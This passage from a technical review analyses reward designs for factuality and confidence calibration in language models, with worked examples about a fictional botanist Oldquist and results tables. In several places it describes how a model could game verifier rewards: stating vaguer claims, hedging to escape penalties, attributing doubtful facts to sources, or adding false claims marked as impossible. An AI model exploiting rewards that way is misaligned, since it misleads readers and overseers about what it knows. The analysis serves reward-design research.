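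That combination discards a lot of information. An answer with one error in twenty claims scores the same as an answer with twenty errors. Another mistake lowers the chance of passing most when an answer is nearly faultless and very little once the answer almost certainly contains a mistake, so the reward gives the least guidance on the worst answers. For Oldquist, adding F to A alone lowers the chance of passing by 0.88, but adding it to A through E lowers the chance by only 0.14.

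*Only Say What You Know* provides a comparison from outside both groups, reporting F1@K on five question sets for five models trained with each reward. Its graded reward includes detail and relevance terms. The last column shows the paper's own supervised method.

| Model | Untrained | Graded reward | Binary RAR | Supervised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 | 63.23 |
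| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 | 69.11 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 | 73.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.78 | 59.47 | 60.08 | 64.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 | 71.79 |

The two rewards are never more than 0.7 points apart, and neither is consistently ahead. The large improvement that Chen, Asai and colleagues found on biographies did not recur. For Qwen3-8B, precision on biographies was 30.7% before training and 29.6% after training with Binary RAR. The two studies measured precision differently, and the choice of training questions or the strength of the penalty might also explain the gap. F1@K doesn't measure relevance, so the comparison can't show whether Binary RAR prevents padding better than the other reward.

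On the Llama models, both rewards raised the score by improving recall. For Llama-3.1-8B, recall rose from 67.7% to about 81% while precision stayed near 63%. An all-or-nothing reward should encourage the opposite. The Llama models were first given extra training to make them reason step by step, which may account for much of the increase.

The supervised method did better than both rewards on every model. It uses VeriScore to mark each sentence of the model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, has GPT-5 rewrite the answer to rely on the reliable sentences, and then fine-tunes the model on the marked reasoning and the new answer. For Qwen3-8B, precision rose from 60.2% to 70.8% and recall fell from 79.4% to 73.1%. The best results came from marking a sentence as reliable when at least 40% to 50% of its claims had support. This cutoff is close to the inclusion threshold for F1@K, which is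 half the score.

GPT-5's rewriting may have contributed to the improvement, but the marks mattered too. When the researchers trained Qwen3-14B on the rewritten answers without marks in the reasoning, it scored 48.1 on biographies, compared with 54.7 with the marks. The marks identify which sentences the model should distrust, whereas the graded and binary rewards both reduce the whole answer to one number before the model learns from it.

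## Hedges in ordinary language

Writers usually express uncertainty with words such as "probably", "may have" and "I believe" rather than numerical probabilities, and models trained on their text do the same. Before a reward can score such a hedge, the reward's designer has to decide what probability the hedge expresses and what the claim is without it.

### From words to probabilities

A designer can start with a dictionary. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, used this one, which comes from a 1990 study of how people interpret such phrases:

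| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| almost certain | 0.95 |
| likely, probable | 0.75 |
| good chance | 0.65 |
| tossup | 0.50 |
| possible | 0.30 |
| unlikely | 0.15 |
| doubtful, improbable | 0.10 |
| almost impossible | 0.05 |

For phrases that are not on the list, they let the language model Claude 2 work out a value from those that are.

If a reward applied the Brier-type formula, 2cz − c², to these values, the best wording for a claim would be the phrase whose value is closest to the claim's chance of being true. The model would state flatly that Oldquist was a botanist. It would say that she was almost certainly born in Norway, that she probably studied at Uppsala, and that there is a good chance she joined the expedition to Kamchatka. The date of her first book, at 0.40, falls exactly between "possible" and "tossup", and her death in Riga is "doubtful". Using these phrases instead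 of exact numbers lowers the expected total only from 2.86 to 2.85. A short list of phrases is therefore precise enough, provided readers interpret them as the dictionary does.

Readers often disagree about such phrases. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, therefore represent a hedged statement by a range of perceived probabilities instead of a single number. They use a Beta distribution, whose mean is the average interpretation and whose concentration measures how closely readers agree. Disagreement has a cost under the Brier score. If readers' interpretations have mean m and variance v, and the claim has probability p of being true, the average loss is:

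(m − p)² + p(1 − p) + v

For a phrase with a mean of 0.75, v is about 0.02 when the concentration is 8 and 0.06 when it is 2. A reward averaged over many readers would therefore favour phrases that most people understand the same way.

Yeh and colleagues use their distributions to rewrite finished answers, not as a reward. Their method estimates how confident an answer sounds, corrects the mean using questions with known answers, and finds phrases with a similar distribution for an editing model to insert. On three sets of questions with short answers, this improved calibration by up to 58%. However, they built their list of phrases from language models' ratings, and people may interpret the same words differently.

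### One hedged sentence under three rules

Suppose an answer about Oldquist's biographer contains the sentence "She was probably born in 1951", and the year has a 0.60 chance of being right. A verifier could ignore the hedge, skip the sentence as unverifiable, or score "probably" as a probability of 0.75. The table gives the expected reward for each way of writing the sentence. The first two rows use a fixed penalty of 0.7 per claim, and the last uses the Brier-type formula.

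| Rule | "born in 1951" | "probably born in 1951" | Year left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the hedge | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Skip the hedged sentence | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Score the hedge as 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0 |

Chen, Asai and colleagues ignored hedges in the VeriScore reward that they compared with their own pass-or-fail reward. For wording such as "may be" or "might be", they prompted the extractor to keep only the underlying fact if documentation, general consensus or reputable users could confirm it. A hedged error is therefore penalized as much as an unhedged one. A model that is unsure of a birth year scores best by leaving it out, and if it does state the year, adding "probably" doesn't improve its score. Whether the model still hedges then depends on other parts of the reward. For instance, a judge that favors confident prose would discourage hedging. If the extractor treated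 "doubtful" the same way as "may be", it would even reverse the meaning, turning "It is doubtful that she was born in 1951" into the claim that she was.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) takes the second approach. Its extraction rules exclude speculation that the text doesn't attribute to anyone. The language model that applies them may or may not treat "probably born in 1951" as speculation. If it skips the sentence, the hedged claim isn't scored. Under a reward that subtracts a fixed amount per claim, a hedged claim then scores the same as an omitted one, so any small bonus for length or detail makes hedging score higher than omission. A precision reward favors hedging even without such a bonus. Stating all six claims about Oldquist flatly gives an expected precision of 0.62. Hedging every claim except her profession raises it to 0.98, although the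 reader still sees the hedged claim that she died in Riga.

The same rules keep attributed statements, but treat them as claims about who said something. "One obituary gives her year of birth as 1951" is correct if the obituary gives that year, even if the year is wrong. A model could therefore avoid the penalty for a doubtful date by attributing it to a source that gives it.

The guidelines in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) treat a sentence about the model's inability to answer as containing no verifiable claim. This works for "I don't know when she was born", which gives the reader no date to check. But "I'm not sure, but probably 1951" gives a date, which an extractor would miss if it skipped the whole sentence.

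VeriScore's treatment of hedges is less clear. Song and colleagues exclude hypotheticals, such as statements with "would be", but their prompt has no rule for "probably". In one of their examples, the extractor keeps a quotation from the basketball player Kevin Garnett but drops the rest of the sentence, which says the sport's history might have been different if he had played elsewhere. Small differences in wording also affect the checking stage. One claim in their human study listed traits, including eye colour, that parents "can" choose for a child. Two annotators accepted it, but the third called the evidence inconclusive because the sources only described what parents "could" choose.

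Some designers penalize hedging words directly to stop models from hedging freely. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, treats unnecessary hedging as a way of gaming the reward. Its judge counts a hedge as an error when the image clearly supports a definite statement. A separate rule allows a few phrases such as "possibly" or "A or B", with the number depending on the caption's length, and reduces the reward by a fixed proportion for each additional one. This makes sense for captions, because the model can check the image again. A model writing a biography from memory may have no way to resolve its uncertainty, and a rule that counts words would penalize it for expressing that uncertainty honestly as well as for being evasive.

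Scoring the hedge as a probability is the only one of the three rules that rewards the right amount of doubt. In the example, "probably" earns more than either a flat statement or an omission, and "a good chance" would earn slightly more than "probably", at 0.36. But the reward calibrates the model's hedges only to the probabilities the dictionary assigns them. If the dictionary gives "probably" a value of 0.75 and readers take it to mean 0.60, the model learns to write "probably" for claims that are right three times in four, and readers trust those claims too little. The training reward can't reveal this mismatch because it contains no information about readers.

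### Saying less instead of hedging

Instead of hedging the year, the model could write that the biographer was born in the 1950s. This claim is more likely to be true than the exact year, 1951, because it also covers nine other years. Suppose its probability of being true is 0.95. With a fixed penalty of 0.7 per claim, its average reward is 0.25, compared with -0.10 for the exact year.

Any reward that gives all claims equal credit favors vague ones, because a vaguer version of a claim is never less likely to be true than the original. The model therefore gains by replacing a year with a decade, or a decade with a century. Band and colleagues saw something similar in biographies. Claims from a model that had learned to express confidence were accurate more often than those from a model trained with a reward for correct answers (44.5% against 39.9%). They attribute the difference to the first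 model's larger share of less precise claims.

Verifiers offer little protection against vague claims. VeriScore counts some overly general claims as unsupported, such as "Martha had passed away", which doesn't identify Martha. But a vague claim like "born in the 1950s" is easy to check and would pass.

One remedy is to give the decade less weight than the year. With a weight w on the decade and a fixed penalty of 0.5, the year scores 0.10 and the decade 0.45w, so the year scores higher only if w is below 0.22. The designer would need a suitable weight for every degree of vagueness, and would also have to stop the model from getting credit for both versions.

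A better remedy is to score how well the wording helps a reader who wants to know the year. Suppose the probability is 0.60 for 1951, 0.35 for the rest of the 1950s, and 0.05 for the 1940s and 1960s combined. A reader spreads probability over these thirty years based on the text, dividing it evenly among years the text doesn't distinguish and giving 0.0001 to each year it rules out. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gives to the correct year.

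| Wording | Reader's probability for 1951 | Reader's probability for 1952 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "born in 1951" | 1 | 0.0001 | −3.68 |
| "born in the 1950s" | 0.10 | 0.10 | −2.65 |
| "probably born in 1951" | 0.75 | 0.009 | −2.07 |
| "born in the 1950s, probably in 1951" | 0.75 | 0.028 | −1.89 |

The last wording scores highest because it shows the reader which details the model gives with high confidence and which with low confidence. The designer doesn't need to add a separate penalty for vagueness, because a vague answer leaves the reader with a lower probability for the correct year. If the question were only about the decade, "born in the 1950s" would score as well as the exact year.

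### A reward based on what readers learn

Band and colleagues at Stanford University built their training method on this idea. In their setup, a person gives a model an open-ended request q and reads the resulting text z. The person later faces a related question x, whose correct answer is y, and uses the text to assign a probability to each possible answer. These probabilities form the forecast f(x, z).

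A model is linguistically calibrated for a reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated after reading its text. The strictest version of this definition requires that whenever readers assign a particular set of probabilities to the possible answers, each answer is correct as often as its probability implies. A weaker version requires calibration only for the answer each reader considers most likely. Because the definition depends on the reader, the same text could be calibrated for a doctor and misleading for a patient who interprets "possible" differently.

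Band and colleagues chose this definition because people use what they read to make decisions. In their main illustration, a model tells a doctor that a patient's symptoms indicate poor physical condition with 75% probability and asthma with 25%. The doctor can then screen the patient before choosing a treatment. If the model had stated the first diagnosis without hedging, the doctor might have prescribed physical therapy at once. If it had declined to answer, the doctor would have had no diagnoses to consider.

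They trained Llama 2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in four stages.

1. They took questions with known answers from TriviaQA, and a language model turned each into a request for a paragraph. For example, a question about the book in which a boy hides in a barrel of apples became a request to write a paragraph about that book.

2. For each of 10,000 requests, Llama wrote eight paragraphs. Claude 2 merged them into one, with confidence based on how many of the eight made each claim. If six of eight paragraphs named *Treasure Island*, the merged text might give it a 75% chance. Training Llama on these texts taught it to write such statements by itself.

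3. Claude then acted as the reader, with instructions to ignore what it already knew about the answer. Because consulting Claude throughout training would have been too expensive, two smaller models learned to imitate it, using 20,000 further questions. One listed the answers that a paragraph suggested, and the other estimated the probability that a reader would give to each.

4. Reinforcement learning with PPO, on another 40,000 questions, rewarded Llama for paragraphs that led this simulated reader to give the correct answer a high probability.

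Apart from a constant, the reward is:

ln f(y) − 5 × |1 − sum of f over all answers|

It also includes a penalty for moving too far from the stage 2 model. The first term is the log score, with f(y) clipped at 0.0001. The second term is needed because the simulated reader estimates each answer's probability separately, so the estimates may not add up to 1. Without it, a paragraph that stated three different answers with certainty would get the maximum score if any of them was correct. Multiplying an honest set of probabilities by 1.5 would raise the first term by ln 1.5, about 0.41, but the second term would subtract 2.5. Band and colleagues prove that the formula is strictly proper whenever the multiplier, here 5, is greater than 1.

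The proof assumes that the forecast can cover every possible answer, which a paragraph can't always do. Suppose the question is where Oldquist died, the only city the model can suggest is Riga, and the reader gives the minimum probability to cities that the text doesn't name. An honest "10% chance that it was Riga" then earns −13.0 on average, partly because the probabilities add up to only 0.1. Stating Riga with certainty earns −8.3. The formula therefore favours paragraphs in which the probabilities of the listed answers add up to 100%, even when the correct answer is probably not among them.

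Many of the published examples have this form. When the trained model wrote about what the inventor Hiram Percy Maxim made for guns, it gave the Maxim gun 50%, the silencer 25% and the machine gun 25%. The silencer was correct, so the paragraph's reward would be ln 0.25, or −1.39. The model trained only for correctness stated flatly that he invented the machine gun, and that statement would get −9.21.

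### Results on Llama 2 7B

The table compares the models after stages 2 and 4 with a version of Llama that Band and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers, without expressing confidence. SciQ contains science exam questions, and BioASQ contains biomedical questions written by experts. Claude acted as the reader except in the second row. For the biographies, Claude split the text into claims and checked each against Wikipedia.

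| Test | Correctness reward: accuracy | ECE | After stage 2: accuracy | ECE | After stage 4: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.3% | 0.367 | 61.0% | 0.166 | 64.7% | 0.108 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6% | 0.404 | 57.4% | 0.163 | 60.1% | 0.116 |
| SciQ | 56.1% | 0.439 | 54.9% | 0.313 | 56.9% | 0.213 |
| BioASQ | 38.0% | 0.620 | 38.5% | 0.389 | 38.9% | 0.342 |
| Biographies | 39.9% | 0.601 | 44.5% | 0.301 | 46.8% | 0.266 |

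The large gap between the first model and the other two comes partly from the way ECE was measured. The first model doesn't express confidence, so in the tests with Claude as reader, Band and colleagues always assigned it a confidence of 1, which makes its ECE equal to its error rate. Comparing stages 2 and 4 better shows the effect of the reader-based reward. The reward cut ECE by about a third on TriviaQA and SciQ, but only by about 12% on BioASQ and the biographies, while accuracy rose slightly on every test.

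The remaining errors on unfamiliar material are mostly overconfidence. On BioASQ, an ECE of 0.342 with 39% accuracy could hardly come from underconfidence, because the model's average confidence would have to be near 5%. One published paragraph is about the enzymes that amino acids need to activate mTORC1, a protein complex that regulates cell growth. In it, the model gives 70% to mTORC1 itself, 20% to an enzyme called Rheb, and only 10% to the correct answer, the Rag enzymes. The preference for lists that add up to 100% may contribute to this, although a model that knows little biomedicine could be overconfident without it.

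The human results support using a simulated reader, with some reservations. In a small sample, people's interpretations of the final model's confidence correlated at 0.886 with one another, but only at 0.626 with Claude's. Band and colleagues had also dropped five of their fifteen annotators because their answers agreed too little with Claude's, so the remaining ten may read more like Claude than most people do. Many of the trained model's statements also use percentages, which leave little to interpret, so the experiment is better evidence about probabilities written into sentences than about words such as "probably".

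### Which questions, and which reader

A reader-based reward avoids several problems with counting claims. Splitting a fact in two or repeating it doesn't raise the reward unless it changes the reader's forecast. Ten true statements about botany don't raise it either, because they don't help anyone answer a question about Oldquist's birthplace. No verifier has to decide what counts as one claim or whether a hedged sentence is verifiable.

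The tradeoff is that the value of a hedge depends on which questions are asked. Suppose a question asks whether Oldquist died in Riga, and a reader with no information would answer 0.5. If the reader takes "doubtful" to mean 0.10, writing that this is doubtful raises the expected score from −0.69 to −0.33. Writing that she was almost certainly born in Norway helps just as much on a question about whether she was born there, if the reader takes "almost certainly" to mean 0.90. If the question instead asks where she died, the remark about Riga is almost useless.

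Band and colleagues also made choosing details easier than it would be in practice. They built each training request from the question that the reader would later be asked, so the request indicated which fact mattered. A request for a biography of Oldquist gives no such indication. To teach a model what to include, a designer would have to draw several questions for each biography, in proportion to how often people want to know the answers, and trivia questions are a poor guide to how often they do.

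If no question tests a claim, the claim receives no score, however confidently it is stated. The paragraph about the book with the apple barrel gives *Treasure Island* a 75% chance, then ends by stating with certainty that the tale is beloved by generations of readers. Most of the other published examples end with a similar generality. The reward neither encourages nor discourages these endings.

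The simulated reader can also introduce errors. Reinforcement learning rewards any wording that raises the reader's forecast for the correct answer, including wording that a person would understand differently. Band and colleagues limited this by penalising departures from the stage 2 model and by testing five candidates for the final model with Claude as the reader.

Later researchers have mostly kept either the reader or the verbal confidence. CapRL rewards an image caption if a language model that can't see the image can answer questions from the caption, but it doesn't score the confidence of those answers. LoGU uses preference pairs to train models to flag uncertain claims in words. Zhang and colleagues accept that people understand such wording more easily, but they chose numerical scores for LoVeC because software can process them more reliably and the surrounding text stays unchanged.

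*ClaimDiff-RL* raises another objection to rewards like CapRL's. A reader's correct answer doesn't show which claims helped, so the reward reinforces any false sentences along with the useful ones, as other single scores for a whole answer do. This objection applies equally to Band and colleagues' method.

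## Turning claim scores into a training signal

Even if a verifier labels every claim correctly, the model can still get a poor training signal, because standard GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the advantage is uniform for any reward that depends only on the finished output.

In the earlier group of four Oldquist rollouts, two of the twelve stated claims (D in rollout 2 and A in rollout 4) received an advantage with the wrong sign. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same error in real text by splitting a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's work on 100 multi-step questions into single facts. Reasoning steps often mixed true and false facts, and a shared score gave a substantial portion of the facts the wrong sign.

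### How honest confidence can lose

The problem gets worse when the model also states its confidence, because the shared advantage then has to teach it both what to claim and how sure to sound. Liu and Wang tested a reward that joins the two aims. With z for the outcome, c for the stated confidence and ε for a fixed cost, the reward is the sum over claims of:

z + 1 − (z − c)² − ε

Suppose that ε is 0.6, that the evidence again supports A, B, C and E, and that two rollouts make four claims each.

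| Rollout | Claims and stated confidence | Claim part: sum of z − 0.6 | Confidence part: sum of 1 − (z − c)² | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 0.98, B 0.90, D 0.60, F 0.10 | −0.40 | 3.62 | 3.22 |
| 2 | A, B, C and D, all at 1.00 | 0.60 | 3.00 | 3.60 |

Rollout 1 gives honest probabilities and has the better average Brier score, 0.10 compared with 0.25. It still loses because rollout 2 happens to contain one more true claim. Both rollouts include D, which is false here. The update makes the model less likely to write 0.60 beside D and more likely to write 1.00.

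If rollout 1 had made the same claims as rollout 2 and kept its honest confidences, it would have scored 4.17 to rollout 2's 3.60. Over many groups, such differences in claims tend to cancel out, because an honest confidence still has the highest expected reward. The shared advantage therefore adds noise without changing which behaviour is best, but the noise can be large. Suppose an answer has 20 claims, each with a 0.8 chance of being true and a stated confidence of 0.8. Each claim earns 1.6 points more if it is true than if it is false. If the claims vary independently between rollouts, the total has a standard deviation of about 2.9. By comparison, raising all 20 confidences to 1.00 lowers the expected total by only 0.8.

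### CURE

Liu and Wang's own method, CURE, trains the claims and the confidence at different times. The model first reasons about the question, explaining how sure it is of each possible claim in words and then giving a number. It then lists each claim with its number, worded to make sense by itself. In a sample answer about the Haymarket Riot of 1886, the claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before gets 0.4, and the vaguer claim that they killed several gets 0.95. The model's instructions are to list doubtful claims too. A filter then drops every claim below a chosen confidence τ, and a final prompt turns the rest into prose with the confidence shown.

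Training has three stages, all of which use the questions that Chen and colleagues assembled at Meta.

1. The model learns the format. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writes sample outputs, VeriScore labels the claims, and the larger Llama-3.3-70B rewrites the confidence to match the labels: above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. After fine-tuning on 2,987 such outputs, the model goes through a round of GRPO that rewards claims for being relevant, checkable and faithful to the reasoning.

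2. The model learns confidence from preference pairs, using DPO. Liu and Wang sample four rollouts per question and take the one with the worst Brier score. The 70B model corrects its confidence and the reasons given for it but leaves the claims alone. The corrected version is the preferred one.

3. The model learns which claims to make. GRPO rewards the sum of (z − ε) with ε = 0.6, so a claim is worth making if it is more than 60% likely to be true. An output that breaks the format or falls short on relevance, checkability or faithfulness scores −1. The advantage applies only to the text of the claims, and a mask excludes the confidence numbers and the reasoning about them.

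In the second stage, both outputs in a pair contain the same claims, so a lucky choice of claims can't decide which one wins, as it did in the two-rollout example. But the corrections are based on the verifier's verdict rather than the claim's probability. If claim D is false, the corrected output gives it a confidence near 0, even though 0.60 was calibrated. Across many claims like D, six in ten corrections raise the confidence and four lower it, and DPO, unlike a proper scoring rule, doesn't guarantee that the model will settle at 0.60.

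The mask in the third stage also has limits. The same weights produce both the claims and the confidence numbers, so training on the claims can still shift those numbers. The mask also leaves true and false claims sharing one advantage.

The table shows the model at each stage. For the untrained model, Liu and Wang calculated confidence from the probabilities of the words in each claim.

| | FactBench: ECE | AUROC | Biographies: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
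|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.162 | 0.541 | 45.7% | 0.124 | 0.691 |
| After stage 1 | 0.157 | 0.605 | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.618 |
| After stage 2 | 0.159 | 0.648 | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.688 |
| After stage 3 | 0.136 | 0.667 | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.676 |

Stage 2 was meant to improve calibration, but on FactBench it improved discrimination and left the ECE almost unchanged, as one would expect from pairs that push numbers towards the verdict. On the biographies, it mostly reversed harm from stage 1, and the untrained model's word probabilities still separated true from false claims slightly better than the finished model's stated confidence did. Liu and Wang attribute the untrained model's good calibration on the biographies to uniformly low confidence that happened to match its low accuracy, which would explain its ECE but not its AUROC.

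Accuracy on biographies rose by 15.5 points in stage 2, although the preference pairs never changed a claim. A likely reason is the filter, which Liu and Wang set to τ = 0.8 when the model answers. With better confidence scores, it removes more false claims even if the model writes the same list. This also complicates the comparison with Chen and colleagues' method, which has no such filter. Their method scored 47.1% on biographies and 77.1% on FactBench, where CURE reached 84.4%. CURE did carry over to another model, Qwen3-4B, raising its AUROC on FactBench from 0.512 to 0.661.

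Liu and Wang then varied ε and τ together and plotted accuracy against recall, the share of a reference list of claims that the answer covers. Each ε requires a separate training run and produces its own curve. Raising τ moves along that curve without retraining, giving more accurate answers that cover less. The best curve came from ε = 0.6. At ε = 1 the model became too conservative, as expected from the formula, because a true claim then adds nothing to the reward and a false one subtracts a full point. The plot takes accuracy from three sets of questions and recall from a fourth, so it doesn't show the trade-off within a single set of answers.

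### What happened under joint training

To test whether the stages were necessary, Liu and Wang started several runs from the stage 1 model and compared them on FactBench.

| Training after stage 1 | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| Joint reward, 4 rollouts per group | 82.2% | 0.181 | 0.198 | 0.608 |
| Joint reward, 8 rollouts | 83.2% | 0.165 | 0.181 | 0.612 |
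| Joint reward, 16 rollouts | 83.9% | 0.154 | 0.192 | 0.620 |
| Joint reward, 16 rollouts, reweighted | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.621 |
| Confidence alone with GRPO, 16 rollouts, reweighted | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.197 | 0.602 |
| Confidence alone with DPO (stage 2) | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
| Stages 2 and 3 | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |

Joint training raised accuracy nearly as much as the staged version but hardly improved the AUROC. About 95% of the confidence scores ended up above 0.9. Liu and Wang offer two explanations. The first is that true claims came to outnumber false ones as the model improved, so the penalty for high confidence on every claim was small. If 84% of claims are true, assigning 1.00 to every claim loses only about 0.03 more per claim than assigning 0.84. The reweighted runs gave the rarer false claims more influence, which lowered the ECE but did not change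 the AUROC. The second is the noise from comparing rollouts with different claims. In the training logs, the confidence part of the reward rose and fell with the claim part, so the confidence part mostly measured whether the claims were true.

The formula invites a different failure, which did not occur. An honestly stated claim with probability p earns on average:

p + 1 − p(1 − p) − ε = 1 + p² − ε

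With ε at 0.6, even a false claim earns 0.4 if the model gives it a confidence of 0. The claim about the death in Riga earns 0.41. The best strategy would be to list every true claim and then add absurd ones marked as certainly false. The trained model instead marked nearly every claim as almost certainly true. One possible reason is that GRPO reinforces only what the model already samples, and a model that has just been trained to write relevant claims rarely generates absurd ones.

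Dropping the constant 1 would fix the incentive and remove a source of noise. An honest claim would then earn p² − ε, so it would be worth stating only above a probability of about 0.77. With the constant, a typical claim at 0.8 earns 1.04, so an answer with five more such claims than another scores about 5.2 points higher, compared with 0.2 points without the constant.

### Does the ablation count against joint rewards in general?

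Part of the evidence in the table concerns GRPO more than the joint reward. Training confidence alone with GRPO didn't improve AUROC, so combining the two aims can't be the only cause. The joint runs' AUROC rose slightly with each increase in group size, which is consistent with noise being the obstacle, but nobody tested groups large enough to see how far this would go. The staged version also had help after stage 1 that the joint runs lacked, because a model almost nine times as large corrected its confidence claim by claim.

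The ranking of the methods depends on the measure. Joint training with eight rollouts had the best Brier score in the table, ahead of the full pipeline. None of these Brier scores is good. If the accuracy figures cover the same claims, a model that gave every claim a confidence of 0.84 would score about 0.13. Liu and Wang give more weight to AUROC, which is the measure that matters for a filter that drops doubtful claims.

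LoVeC, the sentence-scoring method of Zhang and colleagues, also used GRPO with one reward per answer. Its calibration improved greatly, but its reward included almost nothing for correctness. The GRPO version was better calibrated than the DPO version but slightly worse at ranking sentences. In CURE's confidence training, GRPO likewise gave better calibration, while DPO was better at telling true claims from false ones.

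Joint rewards have worked well for answers with a single confidence. RLCR was the earlier example. Wu and colleagues used the same formula with PPO on very hard mathematics problems and reached an AUROC of 0.902, compared with 0.786 for a model trained on correctness alone. Accuracy was also slightly higher (39.5% against 36.1%). Each rollout has only one answer and one confidence, so no other claims can obscure the signal. Liu and Wang's result is therefore evidence against summing many claims and confidences into one GRPO advantage, and against this formula in particular, but it is weak evidence that a model can't learn accuracy and honest confidence from the same reward.

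### Overconfidence from dividing by the standard deviation

Some of the overconfidence may come from standard GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that this division can remove a proper scoring rule's incentive for calibrated confidence.

Suppose every rollout includes claim C, which has a 0.75 chance of being true. Half the rollouts assign it a confidence of 0.75 and half assign it 0.95, and the reward is the negative Brier loss.

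| Outcome | Chance | Reward at 0.75 | Reward at 0.95 | Advantage of 0.95, no division | Advantage of 0.95, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C is true | 0.75 | −0.0625 | −0.0025 | +0.03 | +1 |
| C is false | 0.25 | −0.5625 | −0.9025 | −0.17 | −1 |
| Average | | | | −0.02 | +0.50 |

The exaggerated number often scores slightly better than the calibrated one and rarely scores much worse. A proper score relies on that difference in size to discourage exaggeration. Division makes all gains and losses equally large, so only their frequency matters, and a higher number is favoured whenever the claim is more likely true than false. Training then pushes confidence towards the ends of the scale, much as the linear reward did.

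Bereket and Leskovec first tested this with the log score on simulated questions, where they knew the true probabilities. Their model, which was not from an existing family, chose a probability from 0.01 to 0.99 for each of 20 categories. With division, it learned to choose 0.01 for every category whose true probability was below 0.5 and 0.99 for every category above it. They then trained Qwen3-4B on laboratory results, using groups of four rollouts, to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell.

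| Algorithm | Simulated data: ECE | AUROC | Gene data: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO (compares each rollout with the average of the others) | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

Accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 was almost the same for all four, so a designer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem. Bereket and Leskovec calculated the advantages for the Brier score and found the same bias, but they did not train a model with that score.

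In their experiments, all the rollouts in a group predict the same event. But rollouts of a long answer contain different claims, and much of the standard deviation comes from that variety, so dividing by it should do less to equalize the wins and losses for any one number. The bias probably matters most for claims that appear in nearly every rollout, such as a person's profession. Chen and colleagues already left out the division when training on long answers. Liu and Wang don't report a joint run without it, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the overconfidence the division caused.

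### Separate advantages for the answer and the confidence

Another remedy keeps one training run but computes separate advantages for the answer and the confidence. Ma, Wen and colleagues argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (ICML 2026) that a shared signal makes accuracy and calibration conflict. An overconfident model can lower its average confidence by producing fewer high-confidence answers, but those answers are correct more often than the rest, so accuracy falls. Their proof treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target for its confidence. In practice, getting more answers right also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the conflict is milder than the proof suggests.

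Their method, DCPO, has the model solve a problem and then write its confidence. Correctness determines the advantage for the solution, and a separate reward, minus the distance between the stated confidence and a target, determines the advantage for the confidence. The target combines whether this answer was right with the share of the group's answers that were right. If the two count equally and six of eight rollouts are correct, the target is 0.875 for a correct answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. Including the group's share gives a target between 0 and 1, and the share varies less than a single verdict. But this is the linear reward, which isn't proper, so the stated confidence that maximizes expected reward is the median of the possible targets. In this example that is 0.875, although the chance of being correct is about 0.75.

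Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The figures are averages over five sets of problems, with confidence that the model stated itself.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate advantages | 57.3% | 0.258 |

Separating the advantages for answer and confidence halved DCPO's calibration error (ECE) and added 3.5 points of accuracy. RLCR uses one advantage for both, yet its ECE was close to DCPO's and far lower than that of the combined version of DCPO. Sharing an advantage therefore hurt DCPO's reward much more than RLCR's Brier-type reward. DCPO's lead over RLCR was clearer in accuracy.

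Even that may not hold elsewhere. Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026), in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, also separated the two advantages. On mathematics problems, with three smaller Qwen models, their method matched RLCR on both accuracy and ECE. They did not divide by the standard deviation in any of the methods they compared, which could be one reason the joint reward did as well.

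Their contribution to the credit problem is the choice of average to subtract. A confidence number comes after the answer, so its score depends partly on whether that answer was right. Pavlenko and colleagues compare confidence only among rollouts whose answers were equally correct. Take four rollouts, scored by minus the Brier loss:

| Answer | Stated confidence | Score | Advantage against all four | Advantage against equally correct answers |
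|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | −0.01 | +0.325 | +0.075 |
| Correct | 0.6 | −0.16 | +0.175 | −0.075 |
| Wrong | 0.6 | −0.36 | −0.025 | +0.225 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | −0.81 | −0.475 | −0.225 |

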